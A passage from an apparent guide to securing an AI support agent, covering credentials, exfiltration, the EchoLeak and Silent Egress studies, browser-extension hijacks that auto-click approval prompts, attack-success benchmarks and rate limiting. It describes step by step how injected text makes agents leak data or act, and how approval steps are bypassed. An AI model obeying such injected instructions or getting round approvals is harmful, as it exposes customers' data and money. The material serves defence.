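4. When the token expires, often after about an hour, the software can use a longer-lived refresh token to get another without asking the clerk again.

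A token's scope is the set of approved permissions, such as "read calendar" or "send mail". A token can also have an audience, the one service that should accept it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) recommends restricting a token's privileges. WorkOS, which sells login software, recommends tying each token to the program that received it, so that a stolen copy won't work.

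Giving a token a short lifetime and tying it to one program mainly protect against theft. These measures do little against a confused deputy, because the agent is the token's rightful holder. An agent making one refund a second could empty the shop's payments account with 1,500 refunds in 25 minutes, well before a one-hour token expired. Scopes also leave room for misuse, because a scope that permits sending mail usually permits any message to any address.

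Browser agents often need no separate credential because they work inside websites where the user has already logged in. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) points out that an attack through such an agent produces no unusual login for the security team to notice.

Switching the agent off may not end its access. OpenAI warns that stopping a task might not invalidate a token already issued to another service, while cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. The shop's staff would need to stop the task and cancel the credential.

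### How data gets out

An agent's API calls can move money, for example by issuing a refund, and they can also carry stolen data out. Outbound requests supply the external communication in what Willison (2025) calls the lethal trifecta, whose other two parts are private data and untrusted content. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, untrusted content includes any text or images an attacker could get in front of the model, and external communication includes any channel that could carry data out.

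An agent can send data out without an email tool. Every request for a web page includes the page's address, which can contain a customer's name or a password, and whoever runs the server can read that address in the server's log. A tool that only fetches pages can therefore send data out, and so can an image that loads automatically or a link that somebody clicks.

A single tool can supply all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP connector, which could read public bug reports written by strangers, open private code repositories, and propose code changes that exposed what it had read. Most vendors whose products had this problem fixed it by closing the outbound channel. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until one version gets through.

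### EchoLeak

Closing that channel can be harder than it sounds. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, had several defences around its outbound channel when researchers at the security company Aim found a way through them. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack, which started with a single email:

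1. An outsider emails an employee. The message contains instructions for Copilot but reads as if they were for the employee and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's injection filter lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about a subject the email appears to cover. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts an image in its answer. The image's address contains sensitive text from the conversation or the documents.
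4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which delivers the text to the attacker.

Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites, but it missed one way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on one of those domains would fetch any address a request specified, so it passed the data on.

The employee had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email, but didn't have to open it or click anything. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that covered many subjects.

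Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Ravia writes that, to the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a Q&A page by the same team, says companies could configure Copilot to ignore external email. That setting would have kept the attacker's text out of the context, but it would also have stopped Copilot from helping with messages from customers.

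### Watching the network instead of the answer

The victim of such an attack may see a good answer. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built an agent that automatically previewed any web page a user mentioned, then repeatedly asked it to summarise a page containing an instruction to send a secret from the agent's context to the attacker's server.

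The researchers hid the instruction in the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link. They used it to request the secret either whole or in pieces, and the agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

In the study, an attack counted as successful if a request reached the attacker's server, regardless of what the agent wrote. This happened in 423 runs (88.1%). The final answer looked harmless in 95.0% of the successful attacks, so checking only the answer would have missed them. In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server.

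A request counted as a success even if it contained no secret. But when the instruction asked for the whole secret at once, the first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of runs. Splitting the secret across several requests made each one look less suspicious but made the attack less reliable.

The 88.1% rate is weak evidence of how a current commercial agent would behave. Lan and colleagues tested one small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, with a minimal system prompt and the secret already in its context. They call their rates a lower bound because the injected instructions were simple, but they also acknowledge that the setup favoured the attacker. The finding about harmless-looking answers is more likely to apply to commercial agents, since any agent that makes requests before it answers can omit those requests from the answer.

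They then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Rule in the system prompt against following web content | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Both the rule and the tags | 56.7% |
| List of approved domains | 0% |

With the list in place, the model still attempted the request in all 30 runs and the software blocked every attempt, so the list clearly prevented the leaks. A filter for random-looking strings also reduced the leaks to zero, but with that filter the model made no attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such strings when it is monitored. However, the filter they describe inspects requests after the model has written them, which gives the model no reason to stop trying, so something else may have changed between the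 tests.

The attacker's domain in these tests was clearly not on the approved list. Lan and colleagues warn that real attackers could use a compromised site on the list, or an approved site that redirects visitors elsewhere. EchoLeak sent data out in a similar way, through the Teams service.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's combination but covers more than theft. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

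- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, either through human approval or another reliable check. Adding "sensitive systems" and "change state" to Willison's list extends it to attacks that delete data or move money.

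Meta's examples show how a designer might limit one property without removing it. A travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, so it has [A] and [B]. Meta limits [C] by requiring the user to confirm each booking and by letting the assistant open only web addresses that trusted sources returned. This prevents the assistant from leaking stolen data by writing it into an address it constructs and then opening that address.

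The support agent has every capability on both lists. It reads tickets from anyone, can reach customer records and the payments account, and can send email and issue refunds. The shop can't stop reading tickets, so it has to limit the agent's access to records and payments and its ability to send email and issue refunds.

The filter already restricts each session to one customer's rows, so an ordinary user gains nothing by having the agent email them their own records. A content contributor could still obtain someone else's data. If a customer forwards a supplier's PDF that contains hidden instructions, the agent could send that customer's address and order history to the supplier. With 40 such documents a day, attackers could take at most 40 customers' records a day. Without the filter, they could take all 200,000 in one session.

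Other kinds of harm fit the two tests less well:

| Harm at the shop | Willison's combination | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A forwarded PDF makes the agent email out a customer's records | Covers it | Covers it |
| A hostile ticket makes the agent refund money the shop does not owe | Does not cover it, because no private data leaves | Covers it by requiring supervision |
| A customer lies about a broken kettle and gets $35 | Does not cover it | Does not cover it, because there is no injection |
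| The agent refunds the wrong order by mistake | Does not cover it | Does not cover it; Meta excludes agent mistakes |

Refund fraud shows the difference most clearly. Even if the shop hid every customer record from the agent and blocked all email, a customer could still get a refund by lying in a ticket. The Rule of Two classifies this agent as too dangerous to run unsupervised, but supervision helps only if the supervisor can find out whether the shop owes the money. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary, "kettle arrived broken, refund $35", would approve the refund whether or not the claim was true.

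### Attacks with no injected text

In both tests, the attacker influences the agent through content the model reads. In July 2026, the security company Manifold showed that an attacker could direct an agent without writing any text for it.

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in a user's browser. An earlier flaw, known as ClaudeBleed, had let other extensions send it any prompt. Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. A task started when the user clicked a certain button on claude.ai, Anthropic's website. But Claude for Chrome did not check the browser's marker for whether a click came from a person or a script. Another extension that could run scripts on the site could therefore start a task by creating the button and clicking it.

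The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version released on 7 July and confirmed that the check was missing. Anthropic had not fixed this by 14 July. By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran immediately. Manifold demonstrated the trigger, but an attacker would also need a way to collect what Claude had read.

Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, which is a loose use of the term. Anthropic wrote the prompt, so a filter for malicious text would not flag it. The May fix had limited what a caller could request but had not verified who the caller was. The shop's payments key works in much the same way.

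An approval step doesn't help if an attacker can click the approval button. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes a test of Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks to Claude on another device. The researchers' extension wrote prompts asking Claude to install a software package, and these reached Claude as if the user had typed them. Claude requested approval in a web page that the extension controlled, where the extension's script clicked any "Allow" button once a second. Claude then installed the package.

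The researchers reported no real attacks, and Anthropic has closed Dispatch to new users. But the weakness also affects other companies' products. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists Claude's extension, Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon as products whose agents a malicious extension could manipulate.

At the shop, a malicious extension in one clerk's browser could add notes under that clerk's name to any ticket. If clerks approved refunds on the same help-desk page, the extension could approve them too.

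### Narrower credentials and fixed destinations

The service that receives a request can't determine the agent's purpose, but the shop can encode much of that purpose in the credential. OpenAI describes a token for each task, which the agent's software exchanges for short-lived credentials that cover a specific resource and action. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to do this with OAuth and other existing standards. It discourages using fixed API keys to identify agents, according to a summary by API Evangelist. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft, but it is not yet a standard.

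For the kettle, the shop's order system could issue a token that permits one refund, on order 5512, to the card that paid for it. The token would expire when the ticket closed. The payments company may not accept tokens this specific, so the separate service that now holds the payments key would check them and then make the payment itself. It would also set the maximum from the shop's own records:

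maximum refund = min($200, amount paid − amount already refunded)

The maximum refund for order 5512 is $35, whatever the model writes. The order system has to choose the order and the card without relying on the model's output, or an attacker could get a valid token for the wrong refund. This cap applies to each order, and limiting total refunds over time would require a separate control.

Fixed destinations do the same for email. The mail service would accept one reply per ticket and send it to the address that was on the customer's account when the ticket opened, because an attacker could have the agent change the address before replying. The reply should be plain text, without images or links to outside sites. Otherwise a hidden instruction could make the agent include an image whose URL contains the customer's details, and the customer's mail program would send them to the attacker when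 it loaded the image, as the browser did in EchoLeak.

The delivery lookup can also leak small amounts of data. Its tracking number field accepts only digits, but the model could still enter a phone number there. If the lookup takes the tracking number from the order record instead, the model doesn't fill in that field.

For unusual payments, the receiving service can ask a person for confirmation directly. API Evangelist mentions CIBA, an extension to OAuth-based login in which the service contacts the person on their own device. The agent doesn't display the question or return the answer, so an attacker who controls the agent or its web page can't click "Allow". The message should state the amount, the recipient and the order, using the service's records rather than the agent's description.

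With these changes, one hostile ticket could do much less:

| Outside service | Worst result now | Narrower arrangement | Worst result then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $300,000 paid to any cards, in 1,500 refunds | One single-use token for one order, paid to the original card | One undeserved refund of up to $200 |
| Email | Any records the agent can read, sent to any address | One plain-text reply to the address on file | A misleading reply to the customer |
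| Other internet addresses | Data sent to any website | Approved services only | A leak only if an approved service passes data on |

One undeserved refund per ticket could in principle still cost the shop $200,000 a day. But to get that much, the fraudsters would need to have already paid for 1,000 separate orders worth at least $200 each. A customer who falsely reports a broken kettle would keep the kettle and the $35 refund.

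## Estimating how often an attack succeeds

The blast radius is the damage a hijacked agent could do. To weigh it against other risks, the shop also needs to estimate how often a hijacking would work. Researchers report this as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In one coding test, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9% of attempts but worked at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios.

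### What raises the odds

Attackers succeed more often when they know the deployment. Someone who knows that the support agent's refund tool takes an order reference can write a ticket that leads naturally to a refund. An attacker without this knowledge has to guess which tools exist and what inputs they accept.

Seeing the agent's replies also helps an attacker, which gives ordinary users an advantage over content contributors. VentureBeat reports that when the security company Promptfoo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% to 78.5% if the attack ran over several turns of conversation. A jailbreak gets a model to break its maker's rules, so these figures don't apply directly to injection, but an injector who sees replies can adjust the attack in the same way.

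Attackers who have a copy of the target can test attacks without the target's owner seeing the failures. The shop rents its model, so anyone can rent the same one, connect it to an imitation help desk with invented customers, and test tickets there. An attacker could refine a ticket over two hundred tests and send the shop only the final version. The attacker in Dong and colleagues' study had this advantage, because they could revise their malicious skills on a replica before publishing them.

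Each attempt takes an attacker little effort, because software can write the variants, send them and score the results. The number of attempts is the easiest of the attacker's advantages to put into a formula.

### The chance after k attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The attacker's chance of at least one success is therefore:

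1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 1%, an attacker has a 14% chance after 15 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

In practice, the success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula implies. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts, compared with 38% from the formula, and to 63% with 100 attempts, compared with 99% from the formula.

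The formula fails here because it applies one average rate to targets that differ. Suppose half of a test's scenarios can't be broken and each attempt on the others has a 4% chance of success. The average rate is 2%, so the formula gives a 98% chance of breaking a scenario within 200 attempts. But after 200 attempts on each scenario, the attacker would have broken nearly all of the weak ones and none of the others, or about 50% of the total. Repeated successes against the same scenario count toward the average rate but don't increase the number of scenarios broken.

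An attack's chance of success depends on the scenario. An instruction to mention a customer's order history in a reply resembles normal support work, but an instruction to delete the customer table does not, and a model that detects the second as hostile will probably detect it in most wordings. A long run of failures in one scenario is therefore evidence that the next attempt there will also fail.

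The formula is still not a safe upper limit. p rises if the attacker learns from each failure, and an attacker who can choose the scenario will choose a weak one. In the example above, an attacker who knew which half was vulnerable would have an even chance of success after 17 attempts, about half the number calculated from the 2% average.

### Replaying known attacks

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents. In one with results published in 2026, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts, with at least one success against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5's rate was about a ninth of its single-attempt rate on the earlier benchmark. One likely reason is that the competition's figure includes every clumsy or exploratory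 attempt, while the benchmark used strong attacks. The competition also had a stricter test for success, because the agent's final answer had to show no sign of the attack.

Gray Swan turns the best attacks from such competitions into a benchmark, which it built with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its account of how it tested the model before release, was published in September and contains recent results. The version used there has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they had worked on many models. The attacks are meant to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or send money.

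The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within the given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The formula works fairly well at these low rates, because few scenarios are breached early enough to make later attempts on them redundant. Rounding may explain most of the gap for Fable 5.1. Attackers succeeded against it five times in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and the formula gives the observed 1.0% when applied to that rate. Five successes are also too few to estimate the rate precisely.

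Other developers' models did much worse. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The test setup doesn't obviously favour Anthropic, since Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to injection, while the other companies' public services may have included some.

The test still uses old attacks on new models. Models that were targets in a competition tend to do worse on its attacks, because participants tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not targets. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it means the 0.1% estimates only how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks that people devised for other models.

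The choice of attacks can change a model's score considerably. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark, compared with the 4.8% on the version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Gray Swan had also begun testing with Anthropic's fallbacks, which hand some requests to an older model. For the Fable models, the requests that fell back were no easier to attack on this benchmark, so the new attacks are the more likely cause of the increase.

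The average also combines different kinds of work. At 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called tools. Calling tools is the closest match to the support agent's job.

### Attackers that practise

A static test replays a fixed set of attacks, while an adaptive test lets the attacker change the attack to suit the target or its defences, as a determined criminal would. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known patterns and still be vulnerable to new ones. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr and colleagues used stronger adaptive attacks to bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacker moves second because a defence has to exist before anyone can attack it, which lets the attacker design around it.

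For its adaptive coding test, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its own attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Gray Swan trained the attacker on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which inspect the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them. All the models below could reason in writing before acting:

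| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, by the formula | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with probes | 2.05% | 39 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 40 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.39% | 22 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 18 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 with probes | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

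Fable 5.1 with probes resisted every attempt in 22 of the 40 scenarios. If attempts were independent and scenarios equally hard, it would have done so in only one. In the other 18 scenarios, an average of 4.6% of attempts succeeded, so an attacker who knew which scenarios those were would have an even chance of succeeding after about 15 attempts, compared with 34 if calculated from the overall success rate of 2.05%.

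A smaller test, in which models operated a computer through its screen, shows the same clustering. Attackers made 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 across 14 scenarios, and the five that succeeded were all in one scenario. But the two successes against Fable 5.1 were in different scenarios.

The coding table also shows a higher attack success rate for the more powerful Fable 5.1 than for Sonnet 5, mostly because of fallbacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to detect requests that might help with hacking, and Opus 4.8 answers the requests it flags. Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses recorded for Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it handled. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. No request to Sonnet 5 fell back to another model.

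A company that rents Fable 5.1 gets the whole arrangement, so 9.26% is the more realistic figure for coding. A support desk's tickets would rarely look like hacking, but an attacker could in principle add text that does, so that the weaker model handles the ticket. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### The same models against a better attacker

Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Nothing else about the coding test changed: it had the same 40 scenarios and the same 200 attempts at each. These are shares of attempts:

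| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 failed in about one attempt in 37 against the earlier attacker and in nine out of ten against the stronger new one. It did better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but worse against the new one. Even with probes in place, the new attacker broke at least 35 of the 40 scenarios on every model.

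An attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker. The shop can conclude very little from a supplier's figure of 2.68% unless the supplier also says who attacked, how they had prepared and how many tries they had.

The probes' effect also varies between models. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the attack success rate by about four-fifths for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, but by only a fifth for Sonnet 5. The shop therefore can't assume that a filter will work as well on one model as it does on another.

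Fable 5.1 itself was again not hijacked in any of the 2,826 requests it answered directly. All the successful attacks came through the fallback model. This is encouraging, but the hacking classifier had let those 2,826 requests through, so they may have carried milder attacks than the ones it diverted.

### Newer models

These figures go out of date quickly. VentureBeat reported that attackers with 200 attempts could hijack Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, in 78.6% of computer-use tests, or 57.1% with safeguards. Seven months later, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in two of 14 computer-use scenarios (14%) on Fable 5.1. The attackers may have differed, but a fall that large probably reflects real progress.

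Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, that the model performed about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test included. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the model ties with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark.

One exception is that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts. Web pages and tool results reach the model labelled as coming from elsewhere, but pasted text is part of the user's message, so the model can judge where it came from only by its wording. Digital Matters looked for a figure for the size of this regression and could not find one.

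For a support desk, this exception may matter more than the good results. If the shop's software passes each ticket to the model as the user's message, a supplier's email that a customer copies into a ticket counts as pasted text. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, advises marking pasted text. The shop's software could easily mark an attachment, but it can't always identify which sentences in a ticket the customer wrote. Marking may not be enough anyway. In experiments by Lan and colleagues, tags around untrusted web content made no difference, although the model they tested was much smaller.

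Many support desks would choose a cheaper model than Opus. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rate, so the shop can use the comparison to choose between the two models but not in a formula. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A buyer would need results for the new model together with its safeguards and fallbacks, because the fallback decided the score in the coding test.

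### When no attack succeeds

The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. The true success rate could still be above zero, because an attack that rarely succeeds may not have succeeded during the test.

A short calculation shows how large it could be. If each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies:

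(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 129 clean scenarios, the upper limit is about 2.3%. The test can't rule out a rate that high, but this doesn't mean the rate is likely to be 2.3%.

To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 independent trials with no successful attack. Independent trials are easy to overcount. Anthropic's later browser test included ten attempts in each of 110 environments, and no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the company's strongest safeguards on. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.3%. But ten attempts in one environment have much in common, so it is more cautious to count only the 110 environments, which gives a limit of 2.7%.

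The rule also applies only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. In that later test, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 7 of the 110 environments with safeguards off, and in none with the strongest safeguards on. Anthropic had developed these attacks by testing them on an older model, Opus 4.7, so the 2.7% doesn't apply to an attacker who practises against the current model and its safeguards.

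Those safeguards combine probes that inspect incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic points out that an attack has to defeat both. If each missed one attack in ten, the pair would miss one in 100, provided their mistakes were unrelated. The mistakes could be related, though, because an injection that reads like an ordinary business request and asks for an ordinary-looking action could get past both.

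### One target or a thousand inboxes

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks. The test attacker trains directly on the scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts raise their chance of getting caught.

That is partly true of the support agent. Strangers can't see its system prompt or tool calls, and staff ought to notice 200 or so tickets, which would be a fifth of a day's total. But attackers learn something about how the agent works from each reply, and each undeserved refund confirms that a wording succeeded. An attacker with a good imitation of the help desk could test wordings on it and would not need to send 200 tickets.

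The argument is much weaker for attacks on many companies at once. Anthropic notes in the same system card that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing any particular victim. The attacker doesn't need to know any single deployment well, as long as the text works on some of them. Each company receives only one message, so an alarm that looks for repeated attempts won't go off. A mail provider or model supplier might notice the pattern, because it handles messages for many of the victims.

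If the text has a 0.1% chance of working on each of 1,000 agents, the attacker can expect one success on average. The chance of at least one success is 63% if the outcomes are independent, but they may not be, because many of those agents could run the same model behind similar software. In the extreme case, the text has a 0.1% chance of hijacking all 1,000 agents and a 99.9% chance of hijacking none. The average is still one success, and each company's own risk is still 0.1%, but a supplier whose model runs behind all 1,000 would have to prepare for all of them being hijacked at once.

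The fake documentation page that Zscaler found is a real example of such an attack. It worked on 4 of 26 models (15%), far above the 0.1% of attempts that succeeded on Fable 5.1. An attacker who reaches enough agents will therefore probably find some that run a weaker model.

### The support agent's odds

No published test covers an agent quite like the shop's, so its engineers have to borrow rates from tests of other work. Suppose its model and probes do about as well as those of Fable 5.1. The engineers take 0.1% for text that nobody wrote with the shop in mind, from Gray Swan's benchmark. For a customer who rewords each ticket after reading the reply, they use 2%, from the earlier Shade attacker. For someone who has rehearsed on a close copy, they use 13%, from the stronger one. All three rates apply per attempt, and the later columns come from the formula:

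| Attacker | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 200 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends text written for any agent | 0.1% | 1.5% | 18% | 693 |
| Rewords after each reply | 2% | 26% | 98% | 34 |
| Has rehearsed on a close copy | 13% | 88% | Almost 100% | 5 |

The 98% is too high for a randomly chosen goal, since 200 attempts broke only 18 of 40 scenarios in the test that supplied the 2% rate. It overstates the risk less for an attacker who would accept any of the goals. The rates could also be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Coding agents do different work from the shop's agent, and most of the successes behind the two higher rates came through a fallback model that the shop's tickets might never trigger. But both attackers had trained on older models, and a criminal could train on the current one.

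For content contributors, the engineers also have to estimate how often hostile text reaches the agent. The tests don't measure this, because Anthropic chose its browser environments so that the model always encountered the attack. The shop receives 40 forwarded documents a day, or 14,600 a year. If one in 1,000 contains hidden instructions, the agent will read about 15 hostile documents a year. If each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, one would succeed about every 68 years. At 2%, one would succeed every three or four years, and at 13%, about two would succeed each year.

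Under the shop's original arrangement, one success could expose all 200,000 customers' records, an average of about 2,900 records a year even at the lowest rate. A model ten times as resistant would reduce the average to 290. With the original model, the filter that limits each session to one customer would reduce it to about one record every 68 years. The filter would still limit each success to one customer if the engineers had guessed the rate wrong.

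## What rate limits stop and what they do not

An attacker's chance of success rises with the number of attempts, so a rate limit is an obvious defence. The shop could limit tickets, database rows or refunds. Any of these limits would hamper an attacker in a hurry, but would do much less to stop one who can wait for the allowance to renew.

### The token bucket

Many limiters use an algorithm called a token bucket, in which a token is simply a permit to do one thing. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, explains it with packets of network data. It works the same way with support tickets:

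1. Each customer has a notional bucket that holds up to B tokens and starts full.
2. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r, and any that don't fit are lost.
3. Each ticket the customer sends uses up one token.
4. If less than one token is left, the shop can refuse the ticket, hold it until a token arrives, or accept it at lower priority.

Suppose the bucket holds four tokens and gains one every three hours. A customer who writes once an hour from noon can send five tickets. At five o'clock the bucket holds only two-thirds of a token, so the sixth ticket exceeds the limit.

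However customers time their tickets, they can't spend more tokens than the bucket held at the start plus those that have arrived since. In any period of length t, the total is therefore at most:

B + r·t

The internet standard *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) requires network traffic to stay within this bound over every period of time.

The longer the period, the more r matters relative to B. If B is 20 tickets, r is 20 a day and the bucket starts full, a customer can send up to 40 tickets in the first day and 620 over 30 days. Doubling B would add 20 tickets to the 30-day maximum, while doubling r would add 600. Tokens that overflow the bucket are lost, so an attacker who takes a week off can't catch up later, but a program that sends a ticket whenever a token arrives loses none.

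The limiter has to be ordinary software outside the model. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI systems that test networks for weaknesses, describes an instruction such as "do not spend more than one hour" as a request rather than a control. Such an instruction can fail because of random variation in the model's output, an overfull context or an injected instruction.

The limiter also needs to deduct tokens before an action starts. Otherwise, two refund calls made at the same moment could both pass the check before the software counts either one. *Agent libOS* (2026) presents a runtime that reserves the most an operation could use, then corrects the figure afterwards. It also counts each process's work against the process that started it, so an agent can't gain a fresh allowance by launching helpers.

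### Choosing what to count

A rate limit on the wrong unit may have almost no effect. WhatsApp lets a phone upload its address book to find out which contacts have accounts. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, used this feature to check 63 billion possible phone numbers from one server with five accounts. They found 3.5 billion registered users and met no effective limit. A cap on requests might not have helped much, because each request contained 50,000 numbers, so a session could check 7,000 numbers a second with only one request about every seven seconds.

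WhatsApp has since begun counting how many different accounts each user looks up. This distinguishes the attack from normal use much better, because an honest user may check a whole address book at once but has far fewer than a billion contacts.

For an agent, each unit constrains a different attacker:

| Unit | Attacker it constrains | How the attacker can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests or tickets | Someone who rewords an attack after each reply | Ask for more in each ticket |
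| Model tokens | Someone running up the model bill | Use tools that consume few model tokens |
| Tool calls | Someone who keeps the agent in a loop | Make one call that reads or changes a great deal |
| Distinct rows returned | Someone copying the database | Take the most valuable rows first |
| Bytes sent out | Someone removing data in bulk | Steal something short, such as a password |
| Money | Someone collecting undeserved refunds | Stay under the cap and return the next day |
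| Irreversible actions | Someone who wants to destroy data | Do all the damage in one action |

*SoK* recommends limiting the size and rate of outputs to deter covert theft. At 200 bytes each, the shop's 200,000 customer records total 40 megabytes, so a byte limit could slow their theft considerably. It would not protect the database owner's password, which might be only 20 bytes long. The database's time limit is still necessary because a limit on rows returned might not stop the comparison of 40 billion customer pairs, which could return very few rows.

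Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, show why a cap on the number of calls is a poor substitute for a cap on model tokens. Because each new prompt usually repeats earlier tool results, the company pays for the same text again and again. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T more, then N calls to the model use this many input tokens:

N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

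With P at 1,000 and T at 2,000, ten calls use 100,000 tokens and twenty use 400,000. An attacker who controls a tool can also increase T by padding its results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary session.

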